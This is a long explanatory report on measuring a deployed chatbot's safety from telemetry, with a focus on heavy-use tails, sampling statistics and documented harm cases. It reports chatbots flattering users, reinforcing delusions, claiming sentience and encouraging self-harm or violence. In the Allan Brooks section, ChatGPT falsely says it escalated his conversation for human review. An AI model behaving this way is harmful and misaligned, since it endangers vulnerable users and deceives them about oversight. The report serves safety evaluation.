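# Weighting rare heavy-use interactions when judging a deployed model's safety

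## Why an average over ordinary chats can miss serious harm

Companies that run AI chatbots keep records, called telemetry, of how people use the chatbots and how the models reply. Judging a deployed model's safety from telemetry means working out how often the model fails seriously, how bad those failures are and who experiences them, and then deciding whether the model should stay in service as it is. A serious failure here is a reply that could contribute to grave harm, such as by encouraging self-harm or confirming a delusion.

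Tests before release cannot show on their own whether a deployed model is safe. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, gives two reasons: a controlled test cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and a model may answer the same input differently on different occasions. NIST's workshops in 2025 brought in about 200 outside experts, and practitioners complained that there are no agreed standards for monitoring. One said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how."

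The records are also incomplete. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI, excluded temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from outside software, conversations with file attachments and all users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Each exclusion has a good reason, usually privacy, but people may plausibly use temporary chats for some of the subjects a safety reviewer would most want to see.

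Even with complete records, a plain average can hide serious failures that aren't spread evenly across conversations, because most conversations are short and ordinary. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint study by OpenAI and MIT, warned that effects on a small population "may not be noticeable when averaging or sampling across the whole platform". Averaging dilutes the failures with millions of harmless replies, while a sample may not include any failures at all.

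### Rate, count and severity

A rate is the number of failures divided by the number of chances to fail, such as replies or conversations. A count is the number of failures in a given period, and severity is how bad each one is. People often confuse these, but a reassuringly low rate can still produce an alarming number of failures if there are enough chances to fail.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers had a language model grade each relevant conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, from none to severe. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild, while confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information counts as severe. They found severe potential in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day at 100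 million daily conversations. Both figures depend on where the researchers drew the line for "severe". Including moderate cases would have raised both with no change in the model. The grades also measure potential for harm, which is easier to see in a transcript than harm itself. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, probably an underestimate, since people rarely come back to report what happened next.

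An average depends on the mix of traffic. In the same data, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions. The figure was under 1% for software development, which made up roughly 40% of use. If programmers doubled their use, the overall rate would fall, even though conversations about relationships would be no safer.

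Growth has the opposite effect, raising the count while the rate stays the same. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that around 0.15% of weekly users have conversations containing explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* applied the company's percentages to more than 800 million weekly users, which gives 1.2 million people. By autumn 2026, ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Press.pl's *OpenAI*, an item in the Polish trade press. If the 0.15% still held, that would be 1.8 million people. A bad reply would be dangerous to these people, but the figure doesn't measure how many received one. OpenAI also cautioned that because these events are so rare, small differences in method can change the reported numbers substantially.

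Severity can't be reduced to either of the other two. It is an ethical question how many uncorrected statistics are as bad as one confirmed delusion, and more data won't answer it.

### A platform with a million users

This table covers one week on a fictional platform, kept small so the arithmetic is easier to follow. All the numbers are invented.

| | Light users | Heavy users | Whole platform |
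|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 990,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Conversations per user | 4 | 5 | about 4 |
| Replies per conversation | 2.5 | 40 | about 3 |
| Conversations | 3,960,000 | 50,000 | 4,010,000 |
| Replies | 9,900,000 | 2,000,000 | 11,900,000 |
| Serious failures per reply | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 | about 1 in 108,000 |
| Expected serious failures | about 10 | 100 | about 110 |

The provider of this platform could truthfully announce that 99.999% of the model's replies contain no serious failure. But heavy users, who make up 1% of users, encounter about 91% of the failures. If an update made the model twice as dangerous for them, their failures would rise from 100 to 200 a week, while the announced figure would fall only from 99.999% to 99.998%.

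Heavy users meet more failures much more because each reply carries a higher risk than because they receive more replies. At the light users' rate, 2,000,000 replies would produce two failures, so the other 98 come from that higher risk.

A stronger objection is that the fifty-fold gap between the two rates is rigged. The gap is an assumption chosen to make the problem visible, and it should not be taken as a finding. But failures would still be concentrated among heavy users if the gap were much smaller. If replies to heavy users failed only five times as often as replies to light users, the heavy users would meet 10 failures a week, and 1% of the users would still account for half of the total.

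### What a clean review rules out

Now suppose a reviewer draws 10,000 of the week's conversations at random and reads all of them, with perfect judgement. Assume also that each failure sits in a different conversation. Then about 110 of 4.01 million conversations contain one, or roughly 1 in 36,500, and the reviewer should expect to find

$$10{,}000 \times \frac{110}{4{,}010{,}000} \approx 0.27$$

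failures. The chance of finding none is

$$\left(1 - \frac{110}{4{,}010{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-0.27} \approx 0.76.$$

So about three reviews in four find no failures. If the reviewer samples again every week and nothing on the platform changes, four reviews in a row will find none about a third of the time. The reviewer would need to sample about 109,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If failures cluster, with a dozen in one thread, for example, fewer threads contain any, and a random sample is more likely to miss them.

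The reviewer does not know the true rate and has only the clean result to go on. Medicine has a rule for this situation. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) addressed surgeons who might conclude that a procedure was safe because they had not yet seen a disastrous complication. If none of $n$ patients has had the complication, they wrote, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about $3/n$, provided $n$ is above 30. Eypasch and colleagues took this "rule of three" from the Canadian statistician Hanley, whose 1983 paper was titled "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?"

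The rule follows in two lines. If each case goes wrong with probability $p$, independently of the rest, the chance that $n$ cases all go well is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With any higher failure rate, a clean run would be a less than one-in-twenty piece of luck.

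If all 10,000 sampled conversations are clean, the upper limit on the rate of harmful conversations is 3 in 10,000. Across 4.01 million conversations, that allows about 1,200 harmful ones a week, roughly eleven times the fictional platform's actual number. The limit is even weaker for heavy users. A random sample of 10,000 includes only about 125 of their conversations, and if all 125 are clean, the upper limit is 3/125, or 2.4%. The reviewer therefore cannot rule out a serious failure in about one of every forty heavy-user conversations.

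The review leaves open numbers up to 1,200, but reporting 1,200 as the likely number would be a mistake. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits like this, adopted out of caution, can backfire when used in further predictions or decisions. It advises using whatever else is known and working with the whole range of uncertainty: "It is better to be candid than conservative". For a chatbot, the other evidence usually includes reported incidents, so zero is rarely a believable estimate either.

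### Long use, intense use and vulnerability

The heavy-use tail is the small share of users whose total use is very long or intense. Discussions of chatbot harm often treat three different things as this one tail.

Long use means many replies in one thread or many hours over months, while intense use depends on how much of their life a person handles through the system at a given time. A programmer may keep one thread going for 300 replies in a month and feel nothing about it. Someone else may spend a single bad night asking the chatbot what to do about every message from a former partner. Sharma and colleagues found users who treated the model as a master or guru and asked its permission for basic decisions. These conversations ran from 6 exchanges to more than 100, so a filter on length would have caught only some of them.

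People are vulnerable when their state or age makes a bad reply more likely to do them serious harm. A suicidal fifteen-year-old who sends three messages is vulnerable but is a light user by any measure of volume. Vulnerability and long use can overlap surprisingly little. In a four-week trial, Phang and colleagues found that people who began with less social contact used ChatGPT for longer, but the correlation was only −0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Having few social contacts is much less serious than being in crisis, so this is weak evidence about the gravest cases, but it suggests that ranking users by hours will not reliably identify the isolated ones.

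Vulnerability can change how the model behaves, as well as how much a bad reply hurts. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested companion apps and general chatbots with simulated users in crisis and counted harmful responses, or "red flags". The general chatbots averaged 6.8 flags per trial with an elderly widow at the first crisis stage, ideation, and 2.5 with a young man at the same stage. On the companion apps, the stage of the crisis mattered too. The share of trials with five or more flags ranged from 30% to 100% at ideation and from 70% to 100% at planning, depending on the app and the simulated person. The percentages are coarse because each is based on ten trials, and simulated users may not respond as real ones would, but the differences are large.

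Conversation length and user vulnerability may also reinforce each other. In the simulations in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), many conversations became more concerning as they went on, and how they changed varied with the user's vulnerability and intent. This kind of harm builds up over a conversation, so a filter that checks one reply at a time mostly misses it.

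The fictional platform's two groups are divided only by volume, so the example doesn't show why replies to heavy users fail more often. The cause could be the length of the threads, the kind of person who writes 200 messages a week, or both. Shorter threads would help if length is the cause, but might not help at all if the cause is the kind of person. Light users are not all safe either. Sharma and colleagues saw signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. At that rate, light users would have about 13,000 such conversations a week, and a reviewer who looked only at heavy users would read none of them.

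Judging a platform like this one takes a series of decisions, most of which can go wrong unnoticed. The evaluator starts from known incidents, which show what kinds of failure to look for, and then decides who belongs to the tail and whether to count replies, conversations or people. The evaluator should oversample the tail, then correct the imbalance with design weights (one divided by each item's chance of selection). A person, or more often a classifier, must label failures so rare that false alarms can easily outnumber them. Before a new model is released, the evaluator can replay old conversations to it and stage long, dangerous ones. The evaluator must then reach a verdict, which is difficult when an update has helped the 990,000 and hurt the 10,000, and decide what to publish so that outsiders can check the calculations.

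## What incidents and case logs show, and what they cannot show

A reviewer who has read 10,000 random conversations and found nothing wrong may still not know what a serious failure on the platform looks like. Known incidents are the quickest way to find out. From each one, an evaluator should extract how long the person had used the system, how much they used it, what the model did, whether any internal safety flag fired and what the company did about the flag. The duration and amount of use help show whether the person was in the heavy-use tail, and the model's behavior gives the evaluator something to search for in other conversations. The remedy depends on the flag and the company's response, because a better classifier would help if the existing one missed the conversation but not if it caught the conversation and nobody looked.

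### Cases with a public record

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who used Character.AI's role-playing chatbots, died by suicide, and his mother sued the company in 2024. Character.AI later announced that it would end open-ended role-play for users under 18, as Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) note in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for homework in September 2024. PolitiFact read portions of the transcripts his family provided, in which he went from asking about geometry and chemistry to confiding in the chatbot. "You're my only friend, to be honest," he wrote in March. He died by suicide in April 2025. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026), an article by psychiatrists and other researchers, reports that his months of conversation with ChatGPT included more than 3,000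 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT allegedly gave him instructions and offered to help with a suicide note. His parents sued OpenAI. In August 2025 the company described changes to ChatGPT, including referrals to crisis lines and human review when a user seemed at risk of physical harm.

Allan Brooks's case has had the closest outside analysis. Over nearly a month in the spring of 2025, ChatGPT's replies encouraged him to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands, that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that signals from his future self showed he could not die. With his permission, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analyzed more than a million words of transcripts. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) writes that when Brooks finally tried to report the episode inside the chat, ChatGPT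 replied that it had escalated the conversation, and later that "multiple critical flags" had been submitted for human review. ChatGPT made this up, since it cannot start a human review or see whether an automatic flag has fired, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler. An evaluator therefore has to get the flagging system's own logs and ignore anything the model wrote about flags.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, reported severe psychological harm and offered his transcripts. He received an automated screening message, then a personal reply explaining how to change the name ChatGPT used for him, then a generic message about the chatbot's errors. He tried again but still did not reach anyone who could act. A provider that wants to learn from incidents could start by reviewing the reports users send to its support team.

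Adler also ran some of OpenAI's own safety classifiers on the chats. OpenAI had developed them with MIT and released them publicly, Futurism reported. In one sample of 200 messages, the classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*. It is unclear whether OpenAI was running the classifiers on live conversations at the time. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* does describe automated systems that look for harmful activity and an assessment of whatever they flag.

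The percentages are striking, but they come from a transcript already known to be bad. Judging the classifiers also requires their results on ordinary chats, which can contain plenty of justified agreement, as when a programmer's code works. Anyone at OpenAI running these tools would have seen Brooks's conversation flagged, but might also have seen a very large number of harmless ones flagged.

Brooks has also sued. In his amended complaint, published by Tech Justice Law (2025), he alleges that he had no earlier mental illness and that his crisis was the predictable result of OpenAI's design choices, not an "unforeseen edge case".

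Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29, after confiding for months in ChatGPT, which played a therapist called Harry. Her parents, best friend and human therapist did not know that she was suicidal. Months after her death, the friend asked to see her laptop and found the chat log, which is nearly 1,800 pages long. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the chatbot recommended the 988 crisis line, though nobody knows whether she contacted it. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, believes that the chatbot kept Sophie from opening up to other people. Sophie's parents chose not to sue. OpenAI told NPR that it trains ChatGPT to recognize signs of risk, refuse harmful requests and direct people to crisis lines and professionals.

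A grader who checked Rottenberg's log one reply at a time could give full marks to the replies that recommended 988. If Reiley is right, the damage came from months of talking to a chatbot instead of a person, which a grader can't see in any single reply. Morrin argues more generally that people can deteriorate through compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from others even when the chatbot writes nothing overtly unsafe.

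Heavy use can also build up quickly. Wong's *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis* cites a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT answered 1,460 messages from one manic user in 48 hours, or about one every two minutes.

| | Length of use | Reported volume | How the conversations came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | About seven months | Over 3,000 messages about his mental health | His family released parts of them |
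| Allan Brooks | Nearly a month | Over a million words | He shared them himself |
| Sophie Rottenberg | Months | Nearly 1,800 pages | A friend looked at her laptop |
| Unnamed manic user | 48 hours | 1,460 messages | A lawsuit described them |

Messages, words and pages don't convert neatly into one another, so readers cannot use the table to rank these people by how heavily they used the chatbot. A provider can compare them better by counting how many replies each person received per day.

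### The lawsuits of 2026

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. Florida had sued in June on similar grounds. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight new suits share the same lawyers and contain large identical passages. An evaluator should treat them as one set of allegations rather than eight independent ones.

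On the same day, Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits in San Francisco on behalf of private individuals, adding to a dozen earlier ones in California. The state's courts have combined many of the earlier cases into a single proceeding, and the group expects the new ones to join it. All these complaints are allegations, and the October cases had only just begun.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). It also said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

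Both figures and the allegations could all be true. If 99% of teenagers spent 12 minutes a day on ChatGPT and the other 1% spent five hours, the average would still be just under 15 minutes. The figure for learning is also consistent with the allegations, because a teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework, as Adam Raine did, may also use it for other things.

### The logs of 19 users

Moore and colleagues carried out what they believe is the first in-depth study of chat logs from people who report psychological harm from a chatbot. From September 2025 to January 2026, they ran a survey that invited volunteers to upload their logs, and advertised it through public announcements, a private social media site and word of mouth. More logs came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people emotionally harmed by AI, and journalists referred some participants. The researchers excluded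 logs that were not in English, were hard to parse or had no evidence of delusions. Because of the last exclusion, all 19 remaining users show delusional thinking, so the study cannot be used to estimate how common such thinking is.

The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, and two users account for 48% of the messages. The researchers drew up 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a chatbot's claim to be sentient or a user's suicidal thoughts. They had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, score every message against the codes that applied to it, with the three preceding messages as context.

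To check the labels, members of the team rated 560 messages without seeing the model's answers. For each code they took ten messages that the model had flagged and ten at random. The model agreed with the human majority on 77.9% of them. Some of that agreement is luck, which Cohen's kappa removes:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, about 49% in this sample. That gives $(0.779 - 0.489)/(1 - 0.489) \approx 0.57$, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human raters agreed with each other only slightly better, scoring 0.61 on a related measure, Fleiss' kappa. So part of the disagreement arises because the codes are hard for anyone to apply.

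More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning they flattered the user or endorsed their ideas. All 19 users wrote as if the chatbot were sentient. In all but one log, the chatbot claimed emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient.

Because suicidal messages are so sensitive, two of the researchers read all 81 that the model had flagged and confirmed 69. In the three messages after a suicidal one, the chatbot acknowledged the user's painful feelings in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. In 9.9%, or about seven cases, it encouraged or facilitated self-harm.

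The researchers also confirmed 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts about others. One passage of the paper says the chatbot encouraged or facilitated violence in 17% of cases, but the introduction and a chart put the share at a third. The chart shows that the chatbot encouraged violence in 33.3% of cases and discouraged it in 16.7%. The summary of the published version, by Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026), gives the same figures, so the 17% is almost certainly an error.

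Even the correct figure is uncertain. The researchers checked all the users' violent messages by hand, but they relied on the language model for most of the labels on the chatbot's replies. When they tested ten replies that the model had labeled as facilitating violence, the majority of human reviewers agreed with only three of the labels. The label for facilitating self-harm did equally badly. Both labels are probably more accurate for replies that directly follow a violent or suicidal message, since true cases should be more common there, but nobody has measured by how much. The cases are also not independent, because a few users sent many of the messages. Only three users sent five or more of the suicidal messages, and only two sent five or more of the violent ones. The rate for violence, a third of 82 messages, could therefore largely reflect how a chatbot treated two people.

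### Romance, sentience and long conversations

Certain kinds of message went with longer conversations. After a message that expressed romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a chatbot's claim to be sentient it was more than 50% longer. It is tempting to conclude that this sort of talk keeps people hooked, but the method can't show that. For each code, the researchers fitted the equation

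$$\log R_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A_t + \beta_2 F_t + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $R_t$ is the number of messages left after message $t$, $A_t$ is 1 if the message has the code and 0 if not, $F_t$ is the fraction of the conversation already over and $\varepsilon_t$ is whatever the rest leaves unexplained. In a conversation of $L$ messages, $R_t = L(1 - F_t)$. Two messages halfway through their conversations can differ in how much is left only if one conversation is longer than the other. So $\beta_1$ mostly measures whether romantic messages sit in long conversations. They may prolong the conversation, or they may appear because it is already long, or some users may simply be prone to both. Moore and colleagues themselves say that such messages could either promote heavy engagement or result from it.

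The correlation is useful for finding problems in telemetry regardless of the direction of causation, because romantic talk or talk of sentience may mark conversations worth reading. But the pattern comes from 19 people who had all had bad experiences, and it may not hold among people who enjoy romantic role-play without harm.

The length of a single conversation is a poor guide to how heavily these people used chatbots overall. The median conversation had only 14 messages, so a filter for long threads would miss it. A few very long threads, the longest with 5,067 messages, raised the mean to about 82. One user had 527 conversations with a median of six messages each. Most of those threads would look like light use, but together the 527 conversations contained 25,657 messages in less than a year. Across all 19 users, the average was more than 20,000 messages per person.

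Fourteen users supplied more than one conversation, and each had at least one thread of more than 560 messages. A filter on thread length would eventually have flagged these users, but a reviewer who read only the flagged threads would have missed most of their conversations.

### Cases in psychiatric records

Journalists, lawyers and support groups mostly hear from people who come forward. Psychiatric records can also include people who don't. Moore and colleagues report that Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched case notes from a large Danish psychiatric service and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. A health service also knows how many patients it has, so in principle it can calculate a rate.

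That rate would apply only to people already in psychiatric care, and even for them it would miss cases. A chatbot appears in the notes only if the patient or clinician brings it up and the clinician writes it down. Rottenberg was seeing a therapist who did not know about her suicidal thoughts, so a search like this could easily have missed her case. The notes also cannot show whether the chatbot made a patient worse or the patient turned to it because they were getting worse.

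Clinics and newspapers may be seeing different groups of people with chatbot delusions. A psychiatry resident commenting on *Folie a Machine*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, wrote that the usual examples "really aren't the kind of patients" he would expect in an emergency room or clinic. This is one doctor's impression, but it fits Brooks's claim that he had no earlier mental illness. If the resident is right, a clinic seeing few such people is weak evidence that they are rare.

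Morrin and colleagues propose a more systematic follow-up. Clinicians would file brief reports of suspected chatbot-related episodes, invite patients to donate their transcripts and, with consent, link these to later hospital admissions, self-harm and changes in medication. They aim to move the debate "from anecdotes to denominators and effect sizes".

### Numerators without denominators

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of chances to fail. Case files include an unknown share of the failures and don't count the chances to fail. The Human Line Project had collected 350 cases when Futurism wrote about the 19-user study. Dividing 350 by ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users gives about one in 3.4 million, but this isn't a useful rate because the cases built up over many months, may not all involve ChatGPT, and come from a support group that an unknown share of the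 people harmed ever contact.

The files also don't show that harm is common among heavy users, even though nearly everyone in them used a chatbot heavily. On the fictional platform, the 10,000 heavy users encounter 100 serious failures a week, so at least 99% of them encounter none that week.

Journalists and lawyers then select among the failures. A journalist needs a striking story and someone willing to tell it, a lawyer needs a grave injury, a client and evidence that will stand up in court, and a long transcript helps both. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) described earlier work in which Morrin and colleagues took 17 cases from news articles published between April and June 2025, choosing articles that described the case in detail. Such a collection would be unlikely to include a person who received one terrible reply and closed the app.

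This kind of selection can make a heavy-use tail appear where none exists, or exaggerate a real one. Suppose the platform has 100 serious failures a week among heavy users and 10 among light users, and that one in 20 heavy-user failures becomes public but only one in 100 light-user failures does. The public would hear of five heavy-user cases a week and one light-user case every ten weeks, so 98% of known cases would involve heavy users. If the 110 failures were instead split evenly, 55 in each group, heavy users would still make up 83% of known cases. Someone who saw only the case file would have trouble telling the two situations apart.

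The sources also overlap. Some of the 19 users had already appeared in prominent news stories. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who said they had been through such an episode, and many of the 19 took part in those interviews. An evaluator who adds up cases from the press, the logs and the interviews will count some people two or three times.

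An increase in cases is equally hard to interpret, because it could mean that models have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that more families have heard of the problem and know whom to call. Reports also arrive late. NPR's account of Rottenberg appeared 18 months after she died.

These problems do not weaken an authentic transcript as evidence that a failure is possible, and a single transcript is enough to refute the claim that a model never does something. Brooks's transcript shows that ChatGPT could reinforce a delusion for weeks and then invent a safety report about it, so no number of random samples without such a failure would justify estimating a failure rate of zero for the model he was using. A transcript cannot establish what would have happened to the person without the chatbot, which is one of the questions the courts will have to consider.

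Incidents also show how a model fails, often in ways that someone writing safety tests from scratch would not have thought of. One of the 19 users began by writing fiction with the chatbot and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. OpenAI has acknowledged that safeguards may hold in a short exchange and weaken in a long one. Evaluators can search telemetry for the same patterns or build tests around them, but they have to check each pattern again on the current model. About 81% of the chats in the 19-user study were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. The GPT-5 chats in the study still showed sycophancy and delusions, but there were too few for Moore and colleagues to say whether the newer model was any better.

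## Deciding which users belong to the heavy-use tail

Known incidents give an evaluator patterns to search for, but the evaluator must also decide whose conversations to search most closely. Telemetry does not label users as part of the heavy-use tail, but six markers could help define it: conversation length, total weekly use, night-time use, emotional content, signs of crisis, and age. Evaluators use markers like these to divide the traffic into groups, called strata, before drawing a sample.

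### What each marker can pick up

Conversation length is the easiest marker to compute, and some failures appear only after many replies. But it misses people who spread heavy use over many short conversations. This is a serious gap because the median conversation in the 19-user case logs had only 14 messages.

Total use per week catches those people, as long as the provider can link conversations to an account. The evaluator also has to choose a unit. Phang and colleagues measured minutes, because people exchange messages at different rates in speech and in text. Text chats have no recorded duration, so the researchers estimated it. If the next message came within a minute, they counted the gap as time spent, and otherwise they counted 15 seconds. Someone who spends four minutes typing a message is therefore counted as spending 15 seconds. When the researchers tried the rule on voice chats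 of known length, it tended to underestimate the time. For text, a count of replies is probably safer.

High total use can also be harmless. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) cites video game research in which intensely involved players had better outcomes than lonely people who played casually.

Night-time use is an attractive criterion because measuring it takes only a timestamp and a time zone, and because lost sleep is one way people deteriorate during heavy use. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026), which analyzes students' chatbot use, counts midnight to 6 a.m. local time as late night and compares the late-night share of use in peak and ordinary periods. Comparing people with their own habits in this way would avoid flagging a nurse on night shifts as in trouble every week. But students also work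 late before deadlines, and a link between night use and bad replies is still only a plausible guess.

Emotional content and signs of crisis are closer to what the evaluator cares about. Detecting either requires a classifier, which makes mistakes, and signs of crisis are rare.

Age has the advantage that nothing the chatbot writes can change it, but users can lie about it, and it defines a very large group. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a national survey in which about three-quarters of US teenagers had used an AI companion and more than half did so at least a few times a month. Most of them are presumably fine, so it makes sense to treat minors as a separate stratum but not to define the tail by age.

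### How unequal use is

Most conversations are short, but a few are very long. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots shared through public links. The median conversation had 2 turns and the mean was 4.62, with outliers in the hundreds. The collection probably understates the tail, because people choose what to share and someone in crisis is unlikely to post the transcript. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) compares part of that collection with WildChat, a public set of conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT's models in exchange for their logs.

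Companion apps have much longer transcripts. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analyzes transcripts that users of Character.AI and Replika donated, and *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) covers 50,001 turns from the same two apps.

| Conversations | Unit | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, shared links | exchanges per conversation | 7.5 | 3 |
| Gemini, shared links | exchanges per conversation | 11.2 | 3 |
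| Perplexity, shared links | exchanges per conversation | 1.6 | 1 |
| WildChat | exchanges per conversation | 3.3 | 2 |
| Character.AI, 98 donated transcripts | turns per transcript | 64.3 | 32 |
| Replika, 47 donated transcripts | turns per transcript | 563.7 | 30 |
| Both companion apps, 114 transcripts | turns per transcript | 439 | 47 |

*From Reliance to Overreliance* gives the figures in the last row as averages per user, but they are almost certainly averages per transcript. Dividing the 50,001 turns by the 114 transcripts the researchers kept gives about 439, the average in that row.

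The Replika row is the most lopsided. Half of the 47 transcripts have 30 turns or fewer, so together they hold at most about 720 of the 26,492 turns, or under 3%. The medians for companion apps are somewhat inflated, because *When Chatbots Accommodate* excludes transcripts too short for meaningful interaction. Even so, a cut-off of 30 turns would pick out unusual users of ChatGPT but ordinary users of Character.AI, so each platform needs its own cut-off.

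These figures describe conversations or transcripts. For use per person, the best evidence comes from Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), who followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. They left out anyone who had used it in the previous three months, so that most of the users would be new. The number of days someone used Copilot roughly followed a power law, with many people active on a few days and a long tail of regulars. Because a simple random sample would have contained few regulars, they drew about 250 users for each number of active days, from 1 up to 50 or more. They compared people active on 1–10, 11–25 and 26 or more days.

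The most active group sent more messages per conversation and held more conversations per day. Their conversations were more often about programming (8.9%, compared with 5.1% for the least active group) and less often small talk (1.5%, compared with 2.4%). An evaluator who defined the tail by days of use on this platform would therefore review a larger share of programming conversations.

Heavy users of Copilot were also mostly different from other users from the start, rather than becoming different over time. Individual habits changed little over the six months, and the differences between activity groups were about ten times larger than the changes within a person. But this finding covers things like message length, topic and task, and an average over thousands of people could hide a few who changed a great deal.

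Hicke and Tomlinson also found that WildChat's users most resemble Copilot's most active group. Researchers often treat WildChat as a sample of ordinary use, but an evaluator who used it to define normal use would set the threshold for heavy use too high.

The Gini coefficient expresses this kind of inequality in one number. If $n$ users are ranked from lightest to heaviest and user $i$ receives $x_i$ replies, then

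$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(2i-n-1)\,x_i}{n\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i},$$

which is 0 if everyone receives the same number and close to 1 if one person receives nearly all of them. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* applies the formula to use across weeks, but it works across users too. On the fictional platform, suppose that everyone within a group uses the chatbot equally. Then $G$ is the heavy users' share of replies minus their share of users, which is 0.168 − 0.01, or about 0.16. The same calculation for expected serious failures gives 0.91 − 0.01 = 0.90. Use on this platform is fairly equal and failures are extremely unequal, so a provider can't infer one from the other.

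### The heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode

OpenAI's part of its study with MIT shows how much heavy users differ from one another. Phang and colleagues followed users of Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk with ChatGPT aloud, for three months starting in late 2024. Each day they added the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages to a cohort and kept them in it for the rest of the study. They compared this cohort with a random sample of other voice users.

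The researchers used 25 automatic classifiers to look for "affective cues", such as a user seeking emotional support or the chatbot calling the user "honey". Each classifier was a question put to a language model, and no human read the conversations. Five broad classifiers ran first, for themes such as loneliness and dependence, and the narrower ones ran only where a related broad one had detected its theme. The system made about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million conversations.

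The heavy users triggered every classifier more often than the comparison group did, and triggered some classifiers more than twice as often. The researchers then narrowed the heavy users to the roughly 6,000 who held more than 80% of their conversations in English, and ranked them by how often they triggered each classifier. For most classifiers, most of these people triggered the classifier in fewer than 1% of their conversations, if at all. Only the top tenth triggered it regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations.

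So even among people chosen for extreme use, only a minority made a habit of emotional use. Suppose the fictional platform is similar, and that 1,000 of its 10,000 heavy users talk to the chatbot emotionally most of the time and account for all of the heavy users' extra risk. These 1,000 people receive 200,000 replies a week and about 98 serious failures, or 1 in about 2,000 replies, compared with 1 in 20,000 for heavy users as a whole. Adding emotional content to the definition would make failures about ten times easier to find.

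The second assumption is the doubtful one, because an affective cue is not a harm. A user who thanks the chatbot warmly for a recipe could set off a classifier. Among about 400 users who had also answered a survey, those who considered ChatGPT a friend set off the broad classifiers more often. This is some evidence that the cues are connected to attachment, but evidence that attachment is connected to bad replies is still missing.

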